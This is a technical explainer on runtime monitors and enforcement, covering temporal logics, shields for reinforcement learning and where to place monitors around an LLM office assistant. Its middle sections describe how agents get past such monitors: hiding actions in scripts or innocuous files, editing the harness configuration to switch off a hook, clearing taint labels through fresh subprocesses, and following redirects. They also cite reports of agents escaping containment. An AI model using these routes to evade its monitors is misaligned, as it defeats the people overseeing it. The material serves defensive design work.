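For some policies, a verdict becomes impossible only on certain executions. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) describes a rover that inspects a nuclear facility. Radiation must stay low until it becomes either high or medium. If it becomes high, the rover must eventually move to a decontamination zone, and the monitor outputs true when it does. If it becomes medium, the rover must inspect tanks infinitely often, which no finite trace can prove or disprove. Ferrando and Cardoso search the finished automaton for states from which no verdict is reachable and replace the "?" output in those states with a fourth output, "give up". The operator then knows that the monitor has become useless and can free its memory.

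A firm that wants an answer on policy D can also change what counts as a complete trace. If the trace ends when the office closes, a payment still unconfirmed at closing time violates the policy. Some variants of LTL are designed for finite, completed traces. They are unsuitable for a trace that is still growing because they treat its latest event as its last.

### One monitor for each recipient

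The letters `pay` and `send` carry no data, but policy B depends on the recipient and the amount. If a monitor ignored the recipient, it would count $300 paid to the plumber and $300 paid to an electrician as $600 paid to one person.

Roşu and Chen (2011), in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring*, give a general solution. An engineer writes the policy as if there were only one recipient and puts "for each recipient" in front of it. The tool sorts incoming events into slices, one for each recipient, and runs a separate copy of the single-recipient monitor on each slice. The method does not depend on how that monitor works internally. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (2025) applies the same technique to Python programs, for instance to keep events about different files separate.

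For policy B the simple monitor is a daily counter, since LTL has no means of adding up amounts. Suppose that the assistant proposes four transfers to the plumber on the same day:

| Proposed transfer | Total if allowed | Decision | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $200 | allow | $200 |
| $250 | $450 | allow | $450 |
| $100 | $550 | refuse | $450 |
| $50 | $500 | allow | $500 |

The gate refuses the third transfer because it would take the total above $500. It allows the fourth because that brings the total to exactly $500, and the policy allows totals of at most $500. This depends on leaving the refused $100 out of the total. An implementation that added each amount before checking it would be at $550 after the third proposal and would wrongly refuse the fourth. With a monitor that only observes, all four transfers would go through, and the verdict would become false at the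 third and stay false.

Each recipient takes little memory. A limit of $500 is 50,000 cents, so a counter fits in two bytes, and a bank account number takes up to 34 more. A thousand recipients in one day would need about 36 kilobytes, plus the table's own overhead, and the gate can delete the counters at midnight. But the firm can't fix the number of recipients in advance. An attacker who tricked the assistant into sending one cent each to a very large number of accounts would create a counter for every one. If the table has a maximum size, the gate should refuse new recipients when the table is full, because deleting an old counter would reset that recipient's total.

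Policies that relate several objects take more work. One of Roşu and Chen's examples is a rule that a Java program must not change a map (a table of keys and values) while an iterator is stepping through a collection made from that map. One event links the map to the collection, another links the collection to the iterator, and a third, the change to the map, involves only the map. The tool has to join these links and, when the map changes, update the monitor for every iterator that depends on it. Their method also allows "for each" only at the front of a policy, so it cannot handle a rule that nests one such phrase inside another, such as "for each payment there is a manager who approves all of its parts".

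Slicing also gives a more useful version of policy D. With a separate monitor for each payment, the condition after payment 17 is that confirmation 17 eventually arrives. When it does, that monitor outputs true and the tool can delete the monitor. The policy as a whole still never gets a verdict, but the remaining monitors form a list of unconfirmed payments that an employee can check. The tool never frees the memory for payments that remain unconfirmed.

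### How far a signal is from a violation

Vehicles and robots produce continuous measurements such as distance and speed. Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL to such signals by replacing letters with comparisons between numbers and giving the operators time limits. The formula G[0,4](d ≥ 10) means that the distance *d* to the car ahead stays at 10 metres or more for the next four seconds.

STL formulas have a yes-or-no verdict but also a robustness score, which measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates the formula. For d ≥ 10 the score at each moment is d − 10. "Always" and "and" take the minimum of the scores they cover, "eventually" and "or" take the maximum, and "not" reverses the sign. A positive score means that the signal satisfies the formula and a negative score that it violates it. Suppose that the car measures the distance once a second:

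| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (metres) | 14 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Score for d ≥ 10 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

The minimum is −1, so the car violated the rule by one metre. A more lenient rule might require that at each of the first three measurements, the distance is at least 10 metres either then or within the next two seconds. The largest margins in the three two-second windows are 4, 2 and 5 metres. The smallest of these is 2, so the same drive satisfies the lenient rule with two metres to spare.

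The score is useful when measurements are imprecise. If every distance is wrong by less than two metres, the verdict on the lenient rule can't change. If errors could reach 1.5 metres, the verdict on the strict rule could be wrong, since the car may never have come closer than 10 metres. Scores are harder to interpret when a formula combines different units. A rule about both distance and speed takes the minimum of a value in metres and one in metres per second, so its score depends on how the engineer scales them.

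Time limits also affect which verdicts the monitor can reach. At second 2 it can already report that the car has broken the strict rule, because later measurements can only lower the minimum. If the distance had stayed above 10 metres, the monitor could have confirmed at second 4 that the car had followed the rule, which it can never do for policy A.

Policy B also has a natural score, which is the amount left under the limit. For the plumber's four proposed transfers, the scores would be 300, 50, −50 and 0. Policy A has no comparable score because there is no obvious distance between sending a message and not sending it.

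### What monitors cost to run

In the worst case, translating the formula into an automaton increases its size exponentially, and making the automaton deterministic does so again, so a formula of length *n* may need on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. Formulas used in practice need far fewer. For the 54 monitorable formulas in their collection, Bauer and colleagues found that the number of states was roughly the same as the length of the formula, and almost all of the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. Their tool can also avoid the second exponential increase by computing deterministic states only as the trace reaches them.

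When events carry data, most of the work is finding the right copies of the monitor. Roşu and Chen built their method into JavaMOP, a monitoring tool for Java, and its commercial successor RV. They compared both with Tracematches, which they considered the most efficient alternative. They report that handling more general policies did not make their tools slower than existing ones, although they cite earlier comparisons in which tools with very general specification languages tended to be slower.

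How much a monitor slows a program depends heavily on how often relevant events occur. A Java program may step through collections millions of times a second, so even short lookups add up. The office assistant's language model usually takes a second or more to write each tool call. Looking up a state or a counter takes a tiny fraction of that time, so the delay from monitoring policies A and B is unlikely to matter.

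### What the method takes for granted

The translation from formula to monitor is a proven procedure, but it starts from symbols such as `read` and `pay`, and someone has to define which events in the system they stand for. If the plumber has two bank accounts and the gate identifies recipients by account number, it keeps two counters for the plumber, who can then receive $1,000 a day. The monitor would implement the formula correctly, but "recipient" would mean a bank account, which is not what the firm intended.

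The method also assumes that events come in a definite order. A harness may run several tool calls at once, so a confidential read and an outside message can overlap. Policy A permits the message if the log lists it first and forbids it if the log lists the read first, though the order may be an accident of timing. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) proposes writing such policies in a logic where the order of independent events makes no difference, so the monitor gives the same verdict for every possible order. However, the monitor's size can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials as the formula nests more "until" operators. For a single assistant, it is simpler to have the gate handle one call at a time.

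Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) point out that runtime verification usually assumes full observability. If the harness records that the assistant opened a file but not whether the file was confidential, the monitor can't evaluate `read`. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) handles such gaps by adding three more verdicts, including one for traces where the answer will remain undefined whatever happens next.

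The most serious limitation for learned systems is that each letter must be an explicit predicate. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019), a survey of designs for automated driving, lists monitors based on LTL and STL under precise and correct specifications. Some of these run on dedicated chips and compute robustness scores while the vehicle drives. As with the emergency brake, the score can be no more accurate than the distances the monitor receives.

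Policy C has the same problem in a simpler form. Its formula is G ¬(email ∧ personal ∧ ¬approved), where `personal` means that the email contains personal data and `approved` means that the address is on the list. The translation produces a monitor with two states, one for "?" and one for false. The translation never examines an email, so it would produce the same two states whatever `personal` meant.

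## Where the monitor sits and how it can be bypassed

The finished monitor for policy A is a table with three rows. Most of the engineering goes into delivering the right events to that table and keeping the assistant from changing it. Schneider assumed that the monitor's input matches what the program does and that the monitor's state changes only as its rules prescribe. Complete mediation, Anderson's requirement that the system invoke the monitor every time, secures the input. Isolation secures the state by preventing the program from writing to the monitor's variables or rules. If either fails, the enforcement theorems no longer apply to the system.

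Getting the input right starts with listing every way to send a message, as Schneider called for. For the office assistant, the list includes more than the email tool. A calendar invitation carries text to an outside guest, a shared link opens a file to whoever holds it, and a request for a web page can carry a salary figure in the address. If the assistant can also run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), every program on the machine that can open a network connection belongs on the list. `read` needs a similar list, because a search that returns one line of the salary file also counts as a read.

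A designer can reduce the number of ways to bypass the monitor by moving it closer to the hardware, where many routes come together. But events at that level show less about what the system is doing, so a monitor that observes every byte leaving the machine may be unable to tell a payment from a lunch order.

### The kernel and the virtual machine

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware. An ordinary program cannot open a file or a network connection on its own. It makes a system call, a request to the kernel, and the processor suspends the program and switches to the kernel's code in a step called a trap. A file-access monitor in the kernel adds little overhead, because the program has to stop anyway and the hardware already prevents the program from writing to the kernel's memory.

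Monitoring adds much more overhead when events cause no trap. A policy about arbitrary changes in a program's state would need a check at every machine instruction, since each one changes at least the program counter. Memory protection avoids this by filtering events in hardware. Every memory access is an event, but hardware registers let through accesses that would leave the automaton's state unchanged, so only the rest cause a trap. Schneider noted that a program able to corrupt the filter could subvert the monitor, so the filter needs the same protection as the monitor.

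Erlingsson and Schneider (1999) described another limit in *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, which is that a monitor in the kernel can only enforce policies about system calls. For example, it cannot restrict how helper programs use a web browser's resources if that use involves no system call, because the kernel never gets control. Even policies about files and access rights were hard to enforce. Spencer, Smalley and colleagues (1998) wrote in *The Flask Security Architecture* that systems claiming to support a wide variety of policies gave too little control over how access rights spread, or lacked the means to enforce fine-grained and changing policies.

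Here, a virtual machine is a program, such as the Java virtual machine, that executes another program's instructions in software. Its designers can add the automaton to the loop that processes each instruction. The events are then calls to named methods, which are closer to the terms people use in policies, but the virtual machine becomes part of the trusted computing base.

### Checks woven into the program

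A monitor can also sit inside the program it checks. In software fault isolation, a tool inserts code into the program before it runs, ahead of every instruction that reads or writes memory or jumps. The inserted code keeps each access and jump within the program's own region of memory. Because the check is part of the program, it runs without a switch to the kernel.

Erlingsson and Schneider extended this from memory protection to any policy that a security automaton can express. They built two prototypes of a tool called SASI, one for programs on Intel x86 processors and one for Java. The tool works in four steps:

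1. It inserts a copy of the automaton before every instruction.
2. It evaluates whatever conditions it can decide from the instruction that follows.
3. It deletes the transitions that can never apply at that point.
4. It compiles what remains into code that halts the program when the automaton has no valid move.

Most of the copies end up with no code in them. For the Java version of "no send after a file read", the tool adds an assignment before each call that reads a file, to record the new state, and adds a test before each call that writes to the network.

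Isolation is harder here than in the kernel because the monitor shares memory with the program it restrains. The x86 prototype solves this by adding a memory-protection policy to whatever policy the user wants. This policy puts a memory check directly before any instruction that could overwrite the automaton's state or jump past a check. The first instruction that would do either is caught, because nothing has yet interfered with the check before it, so the check runs and stops the program. The Java prototype relies on type safety, the language's guarantee that a program uses data only in permitted ways, so the program cannot refer to the inserted variables or jump past the inserted code. Users must also forbid some Java features that give indirect access to the monitor, such as loading new classes during the run.

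The x86 checks were expensive. Erlingsson and Schneider ran three programs under the memory-protection policy alone and compared SASI with MiSFIT, a specialised tool that enforces only that policy. The figures give the running time as a multiple of the unmodified program's:

| Program | MiSFIT | SASI |
|---|---|---|
| Page-eviction list (memory-intensive) | 2.38 | 3.64 |
| Log-structured disk | 1.58 | 1.65 |
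| MD5 message digest | 1.33 | 1.36 |

The Java prototype did much better. Erlingsson and Schneider used it to rebuild Java's security manager from a specification about four pages long, and found no statistical difference in overhead between the two. Their version could also skip checks that were bound to succeed, while Sun's always ran its checks at fixed points.

The trusted code was small. The x86 prototype had about 5,150 lines, and the Java one about 4,200, not counting components that any Java system already trusts. But the x86 figure leaves out gcc, the compiler that the prototype relies on to identify the permitted jump targets and to keep one register pointing at valid memory. Erlingsson and Schneider called this use of the register "a questionable trade-off", because it saves checks by trusting more code. Small code can also contain bugs. They noticed a subtle one in the six instructions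 that MiSFIT substitutes for a single memory write, which could let the program overwrite a value that the check had saved.

They judged that neither prototype could become a practical tool. x86 code contains no explicit functions, files or messages, so each policy had to reconstruct them from patterns of instructions, which made monitoring every machine instruction less powerful than it had seemed. Inserting the checks into C++ source code would have restored those concepts but would have required trusting the C++ compiler. They favoured low-level code with annotations that expose the program's concepts and that a simple tool can verify, and Java already came close to this.

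The monitor for a language model has to sit somewhere between the text of a tool call and the call's effect. Checks can't be inserted into the model itself, because its parameters contain no instructions that open files or send messages.

### A hook in the harness

The nearest place to put the monitor is in the harness. Many harnesses let a developer register a hook, a function that runs before each tool call and can refuse it. The hook receives the tool's name and arguments, which is enough to enforce policy B if `transfer(to, amount)` is the only way to pay.

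It is not enough when the tool is a shell, because the text of a command does not determine its effect. *Tether* gives a harmless example, slightly shortened here. The command `curl` uploads a file to a website and `cp` copies one file over another:

```
curl --json @report.txt https://api.github.com
cp servers.csv report.txt
curl --json @report.txt https://api.github.com
```

The report is harmless at first, but `servers.csv` is a confidential inventory, so the first upload is acceptable and the second is a leak, even though the two commands are identical. A carefully written hook could detect the copy in the middle line and record it. But if the agent had put the same copy in a script and run `python tidy.py`, the command would name neither file.

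In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well monitors detect direct and indirect rule violations by agents. They took 38 rules, such as "run the tests before committing", from the instruction files of real software projects and had a model generate three violations of each. In the direct version, the agent breaks the rule with an ordinary tool call. In the script version, it writes a script and then runs it. In the hidden version, the forbidden action is inside a file that appears to do something else. Three defences that work on tool calls detected between 34% and 40% of the 114 violations, and almost none of the hidden ones. ActPlane, which monitors from the kernel, detected 77% overall but did only about as well as the other defences on direct violations. The overall gap is partly due to the test's design, since two of the three versions are deliberately indirect. An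 assistant with a few narrow tools and no shell would have far fewer ways to bypass a tool-call monitor.

A hook also gives the monitor the weakest isolation. It runs as part of the harness, often on the same machine and under the same user account as the commands the agent starts. If those commands can edit the harness's configuration file, the agent can switch off its own monitor. The developer has to prevent this with file permissions or a separate account, so the operating system enforces the hook's isolation.

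### A gateway in front of the tools

A gateway is a separate program that requests to outside services must pass through. It can run on another machine, which makes isolation easier. It can also hold the passwords that the services require, so that requests that bypass it fail.

The main advantage of a gateway or a wrapper around the tool is that it receives requests in terms a policy can use. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) discusses an agent that may fetch pages from a client's website but may not submit data to it. The two actions use different HTTP methods, GET and POST. Web traffic is normally encrypted before it reaches the kernel, so a kernel monitor can observe the destination but not the method. A gateway or wrapper can check the method if it handles the request before encryption.

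Policy B belongs at such a gateway for the same reason. The kernel can't distinguish a $250 transfer from a request for the account balance, because both are encrypted messages to the bank. Policy A also needs some enforcement at the gateway. If the firm's own mail server delivers the assistant's email, the kernel observes only an internal connection to that server, whether the recipient is a colleague or a stranger.

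A gateway misses everything that does not pass through it, including changes to local files and any direct connection that the network still permits. The firm must therefore use the operating system or the network to block the other routes out of the machine.

### The operating system

ActPlane puts the monitor back in the kernel, which the indirect routes all pass through. It uses eBPF, a mechanism for running small programs inside the kernel. *AgentSight* (2025), which describes a tool for observing agents, explains that eBPF began as a network packet filter and that the kernel checks that each program terminates and uses memory safely.

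A privileged process loads ActPlane's rules before the agent starts. The kernel then checks events such as starting a program, opening or deleting a file, and connecting to a network address. The rules cover the agent's process and all its descendants, so they apply to scripts the agent runs as well as to its direct commands. A process that reads a protected file receives a label, and the label spreads to the files it writes and the processes it starts. A rule can then refuse an outside connection from any process that carries the label, which is close to policy A. A firm that uses a hosted model would have to exempt the model provider's address, because the harness sends each tool result there so the model can continue.

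In ActPlane, a rule marked "block" denies the system call before it takes effect, while a rule marked "kill" terminates the process after the operation. A kill rule therefore limits further damage but doesn't prevent the operation that triggered it.

The overhead is modest. Zheng and colleagues measured a 1.9% slowdown when replaying 68 tool actions with 32 rules. Compiling the Linux kernel, which constantly opens files and starts processes, took 6.5% longer with 32 rules and at most 8.4% longer with 100. Individual operations slowed more. With 100 rules, opening a file took 13.4 microseconds instead of 0.58. No rule fired in any of these measurements, so they exclude the time needed to handle a violation.

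Even if a monitor covers every process, its designer must still find every way to act, as Schneider requires. A rule against running `git commit` does not stop a different program from making the same change to the repository, although the files it writes remain visible. Many of ActPlane's misses came from rules that described the forbidden action too narrowly. When Zheng and colleagues showed the rule-writing model the evidence from each failure and let it revise the rule once, detection rose from 77% to 95%. The 95% was measured on the same violations the model had just seen, so it shows that such rules can be repaired, but not how well the repaired rules would cover new cases.

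The kernel monitor also misses unsafe behavior that it cannot observe. In a separate test on 361 office-type tasks, agents without a monitor behaved unsafely in 106, and ActPlane stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of these. The remaining 28 included harmful chat messages, harmful text in permitted files, and changes to a database or an upload inside another service. In the database and upload cases, the rule specified the right target, but the agent reached it by a path that ActPlane does not monitor.

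For isolation, ActPlane lets an agent add rules but not remove or weaken the ones it started with. Zheng and colleagues list only the kernel engine (about 1,800 lines) and the initial rules as trusted. The list should probably also include the rest of the Linux kernel and the rule compiler. They assume that nobody has compromised the kernel, which is many times larger than the operating system that Anderson considered impossible to analyse completely. The compiler translates the initial rules as well as the agent's, so a bug in it could weaken both, although Zheng and colleagues treat it as untrusted on the grounds that its bugs can weaken only the agent's own rules.

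According to the paper, labels spread to new processes and never disappear on their own, but starting a fresh subprocess clears inherited labels when too many have built up. If the agent could start such a process itself, it could erase the record that it had read a secret.

### A disposable copy of the file system

Tether resolves the problem of the two identical uploads by running each command first and deciding afterwards whether to let it take effect. The command runs on a disposable layer over the real file system, so it can read the existing files, but its changes go into the layer. A proxy on the same machine holds each network request until Tether decides. A tracing program records the system calls, and Tether translates them into a short list of abstract actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files and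 releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

In the example, the `cp` command produces a "copy" action, and the monitor marks `report.txt` as sensitive. The next `curl` command produces the same "upload" action as before, but the file's label has changed, so the monitor blocks the upload. The script `tidy.py` would produce the same "copy" action as `cp`, because the translation is based on what the program did.

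System calls do not show everything a program did with the data. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that the contents flowed from the first to the second. This assumption is necessary to avoid missing leaks, but it causes some false alarms. For example, a search through the whole disk opens secret files even if the agent only needed a line from a public one, and the monitor then blocks later actions. Such reads caused 17 of the 74 false alarms in the evaluation.

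The policy engine runs in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. The proofs cover sequences of abstract actions, but not whether those actions match what the command did, which is where the researchers found the bugs. They generated file operations with known data flows, carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, and compared the flows Tether recorded with the known ones. They also instructed a model to evade the monitor on ten tasks. One gap they found involved hard links, which give the same file a second name. Over three versions of Tether, the model's success rate fell from 40% to zero. That is encouraging, though the test covered only ten tasks in a simple artificial environment. The early versions already had the verified policy engine, but it did not help when events never reached it.

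Tether cannot trace every channel. Tracing stops when the main command exits, so Tether pauses any background process still running, and a strict policy can forbid such processes altogether. Tether cannot follow data through a database, and it blocks two fast channels, shared memory and the Linux interface io_uring, because they move data without the usual system calls. It decrypts web traffic only for services that the experimenters emulated. Tether stopped all 344 attacks counted in two benchmarks, but the researchers counted only runs in which it could trace every action. The trusted computing base is large: the kernel, the tracer, the file-system layer, the proxy, the translation into abstract actions, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime.

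The four places compare as follows:

| Place | What the monitor observes | What it misses | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the harness | the tool's name and arguments | whatever a script or program does after it starts | Zheng and colleagues give no figure |
| Gateway | requests to services, with details such as method or amount | local files and connections by other routes | David and colleagues measured none |
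| Kernel (ActPlane) | programs, files and connections of the agent and its subprocesses | file contents, encrypted details, actions inside other services | 1.9% on agent work, up to 8.4% on a heavy build |
| Disposable copy (Tether) | the files a command used and the requests it tried to send | data flows through databases and background processes, harmful content | "significant", according to *Tether* |

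A firm can put monitors in more than one place. Schneider noted that separate components can enforce separate policies, and that each policy then depends only on the component that enforces it. The gateway to the bank could enforce policy B by itself. Policy A is harder to place because the kernel observes the file being read while the mail gateway observes the recipient, so one has to pass its information to the other.

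### A theorem that assumes nothing about the model

David and colleagues state precisely what such a monitor guarantees and what it takes for granted. Their policies, which they call alignment contracts, describe what an agent may do in an engagement such as testing a client's website. The monitor admits a proposed event *e*, given the events *τ* that have already taken effect, if it passes five tests:

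- The target is in scope.
- The contract allows this kind of effect.
- The contract does not explicitly forbid it.
- The cost of *e* plus the costs of all events in *τ* stays within each budget.
- Every declared disclosure of data goes to a permitted recipient.

The budget test is the same calculation as policy B's running total. A trace satisfies the contract *C* if each of its events passes all five tests when checked against the events before it.

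Let *P* be any finite sequence of events that an agent proposes, and let Run(*P*) be the trace that remains after the monitor refuses the inadmissible events. The theorem states that Run(*P*) satisfies the contract *C* for every *P*. The proof is by induction on the number of proposed events. The empty trace satisfies *C*. Suppose the trace so far satisfies *C*. If the monitor refuses the next event, the trace does not change. If the monitor admits the event, the event has passed the five tests against that trace, so the extended trace also satisfies *C*.

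Nothing in this argument mentions the model. The model could be deceived by a web page, trained by an attacker or replaced by a random number generator, and the result would be the same. A computer has checked the proof in Lean. But the proof is short because the monitor applies the very tests that define compliance, and the difficulty has moved into what David and colleagues call the Effect Observability Assumption. It requires that every real effect correspond to an event in the model and that the monitor check the event before the effect occurs. They break this into three obligations for whoever deploys the system:

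- Each real effect must produce a correct event.
- Each event must reach the monitor in time, and a refused effect must not happen anyway.
- The list of disclosures attached to an event must include every disclosure that the deployment intends to control.

Lean cannot check any of these, because they are facts about a particular installation. They are also where failures have occurred in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents under test had reached real systems through gaps in their containment.

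In one of the paper's examples, the agent requests a page on the client's site, and the site redirects it to a different domain. The monitor allows the first request and refuses the second because the new domain is out of scope. This works only if the second request is a separate event. A hook that checks the call `fetch(url)` would approve the original address, and many web clients then follow the redirect without another tool call, so the hook would miss the second request.

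Events can also leave out information the monitor needs. In the paper's model, a network event records the destination, the method and the size, but not the rest of the web address. A request that carries a confidential figure in its address therefore looks like any other request to the same site. If the site is in scope and nobody has declared the disclosure, the monitor admits the request and the theorem still holds.

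People specify the destinations in a scope by domain name, but a name can point to a machine inside the firm's own network, or to a different machine later. David and colleagues therefore resolve the names to IP addresses before enforcement, reject private addresses unless the operator has listed them, and keep the result fixed for a set period. If a name's address changes after that, the operator has to establish the scope again.

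## What a monitor can do about a violation

A monitor that receives the right events in time can respond to a violation in five ways. It can stop the whole system, refuse the one action and report the refusal, replace the action, hold it back, or hand control to a trusted fallback. These differ mainly in how much the designer has to know about the world outside the program:

| Response | What the designer has to know | When it fails |
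|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | which next steps would violate the policy | when a stopped system is itself dangerous |
| Refuse and report | the same, and that the program can try something else | when every remaining action is a violation, or time runs out |
| Replace the action | a safe alternative, and what will follow from it | when the prediction is wrong |
| Hold the action back | which effects can wait, and what to tell the program meanwhile | when the program needs the real result |
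| Hand over to a fallback | from which situations the fallback can recover | when the switch comes too late |

For the office assistant, refusing an action is often enough. When the gate for policy B refuses a transfer, the money stays in the firm's account and the assistant can go on to other work. The designer doesn't need to know about plumbers or banks, because the policy allows the assistant to do nothing.

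### Why stopping fails for a moving car

Doing nothing is unsafe for a car travelling at 20 metres per second. If a monitor terminates the control program, the car keeps rolling with nothing steering it. If the monitor blocks a single steering command, the wheels stay where the previous command left them, which may be just as dangerous.

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem for reactive systems, which must produce an output at every time step. A monitor for such a system cannot halt it or buffer outputs until later ones show whether they were acceptable, so it has to output a correct value immediately.

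Bloem and colleagues use the example of a controller for the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The monitor needs no memory to enforce the first two rules. If an emergency vehicle is approaching, the monitor shows red to both roads. If the controller gives both roads green at any other time, the monitor turns the farm road's light red. A monitor that always showed red would also satisfy the rules, so Bloem and colleagues also require the monitor to change the controller's output only when necessary, and as little as possible.

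The rule about passing through red is harder to enforce because it depends on the previous lights. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller then outputs green for both roads. The monitor can correct this to green for the farm road alone or to red for both, but it can't determine which of them a working controller would have produced, so it tracks both possibilities. If the controller next gives green to the highway alone, the rule would allow that after red for both, so the monitor doesn't count a second violation. Bloem and colleagues also limit the monitor to *k* consecutive steps of deviation after a violation. If another violation occurs during those steps, the monitor enters a fail-safe mode in which it enforces the rules but no longer keeps its output close to the controller's.

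Factories also need continuous output. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, use edit automata to protect the small computers that operate pumps and valves. Their monitor suppresses wrong commands and sends correct ones if an infected controller fails to. It runs on separate hardware with no internet or USB access, and its design guarantees that it never halts the controller. They tested it on a simulated water-treatment plant with five kinds of malware. They allow for malware that falsifies the readings the controller passes on, but assume that nobody has tampered with the sensors.

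### Handing over in time

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, replaces the whole controller instead of correcting individual outputs. Like the emergency brake that Rueß and Burton describe, it combines an untrusted controller, a verified fallback and a switch.

The switch has to act while the fallback can still recover, which may be well before anything goes wrong. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the switch decides every half second. Braking from speed *v* at rate *b* takes *v*²/(2*b*) metres, so the car could stop within 40 metres if the fallback took over now.

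But the learned controller might accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared until the next decision. At that rate, the car would cover 10.25 metres in the half second and reach 21 metres per second, from which it needs 44.1 metres to stop. The switch can therefore leave the learned controller in charge only if the obstacle is more than 54.35 metres away. At 50 metres the fallback can still stop the car in time, but half a second later it might not be able to.

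A stronger fallback lets the learned controller keep control for longer. If the brakes can slow the car at 8 metres per second squared, the threshold falls to about 38 metres. The calculation uses only one fact about the learned controller, how hard it can make the car accelerate, so the result holds for any neural network, however badly trained.

The fallback can also be a person. Aircraft autopilots, for example, rely on a human operator as the last resort (Rueß, 2022, *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*). The switch must then happen early enough for the operator to react. Some designs also trigger the fallback when a detector finds that the network's input is unlike its training data.

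### Shields

For a braking car, a formula gives the situations from which the fallback can recover. For a type of monitor called a shield, an algorithm calculates these situations from a policy and a model of the environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, developed shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Without protection, those errors can include the accidents the designer wants to avoid.

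They build the shield as follows:

1. Translate the safety policy into an automaton, as for policy A.
2. Describe the environment as another automaton, which may be coarse but must allow everything that can really happen.
3. Combine the two into a game. In each round the environment makes any move that the model allows, and then the system chooses an action. The system loses if it violates the policy.
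4. Find the states from which the system can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. The algorithm starts with all states that do not violate the policy. It deletes any state where some move by the environment leaves the system no action that leads to a remaining state, and repeats this until there is nothing left to delete.
5. During operation, overrule an action only if it would leave the remaining states.

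Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in while the inlet valve is open, and 0 to 1 litres flow out whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. A learning program controls the valve and tries to save energy, without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

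Suppose the program opens the valve at 95 litres. A monitor that checked only the next second would allow this, because the level can rise to at most 97. A second later, the level might be 99. Closing the valve then would break the rule about wear, but leaving it open for the one more second required could bring the level to 101. The mistake was therefore opening the valve at 95 litres.

The shield prevents this by blocking the program from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow add 6 litres, which brings the level to at most 99, just below the limit. Once the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may open again, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. This leaves at least 1 litre in the tank. The thresholds are found automatically by solving the game, which has 602 states.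 Building the shield took less than a second.

The shield also forbids an action only when the model allows some sequence of events in which that action would lead to a violation that no later action could prevent.

Alshiekh and colleagues compared learning with and without shields on four tasks:

| Task | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a grid | avoid walls, a moving opponent and long stays on a bomb | only unshielded robots incurred penalties for violations; shielded ones tended to learn faster |
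| Simulated car | do not hit a wall | the shielded car never crashed and learned faster; the unshielded one was still crashing at the end |
| Submarine video game | surface before oxygen runs out, but not without a reason | no violations with the shield, and no change in learning |
| Water tank | the rules above | both reached an optimal strategy, the shielded programs much sooner |

Part of the gain in speed on the grid came from the robot's ability to learn about several actions from a single step. It ranked up to three actions, and the shield chose the highest-ranked safe one. On the larger grid, the only robot that found the best path was a shielded one that ranked three actions and received no penalty when the shield corrected them.

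The conditions favoured the shields. The grid models were exact, and in the video game, the learning program received only images of the screen, while the shield got the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator. A shield for a real submarine would need instruments to measure both.

A shield can limit the learner to safe actions in advance, or replace an unsafe action with a safe one after the learner chooses it. Replacement also works for a controller that has finished training. But if the shield replaces unsafe actions during training, the learner may never stop proposing them, in which case the shield has to stay in place after training.

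### Allowing some risk

The water-tank shield guards against everything the model allows, however unlikely. This is too strict for a robot on slippery ground beside lava, where any step might end in a slide. If no action is completely safe, the algorithm deletes every state and produces no shield.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), by Nils Jansen and colleagues, describes a probabilistic shield, which calculates how likely each action is to lead to a violation and blocks those that are too risky. Jansen and colleagues tested theirs on Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse, with a horizon of 10 steps. A short horizon keeps the calculation manageable, but the shield can miss dangers that develop more slowly.

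*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates shielding for small grid worlds. One function call generates the model, and a standard tool computes the lowest achievable probability of ever falling into the lava. In another test world, an adversary chases the learner, and the shield assumes that the adversary always makes the most dangerous move. The learner can then learn its task without first learning how to escape. Generating the model from the simulated world also ensures that the two match, which can't be ensured for a model of a real road.

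### When the model is wrong

Every guarantee so far depends on the model of the environment. On an icy road, the car might brake at only 3 metres per second squared, so stopping from 20 metres per second would take about 67 metres. At 55 metres, the switch in the earlier example would still leave the learned controller in charge, although even the fallback could no longer stop in time. Similarly, if 3 litres a second could flow into the water tank, opening the valve at 93 litres could cause an overflow.

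Alshiekh and colleagues make this dependence explicit in the game. If the environment does something that the model rules out, the system wins automatically, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. After such an event, the shield therefore allows every action, just when caution would be most useful. But the event also shows that the model is wrong, so an engineer could use it to trigger a fallback.

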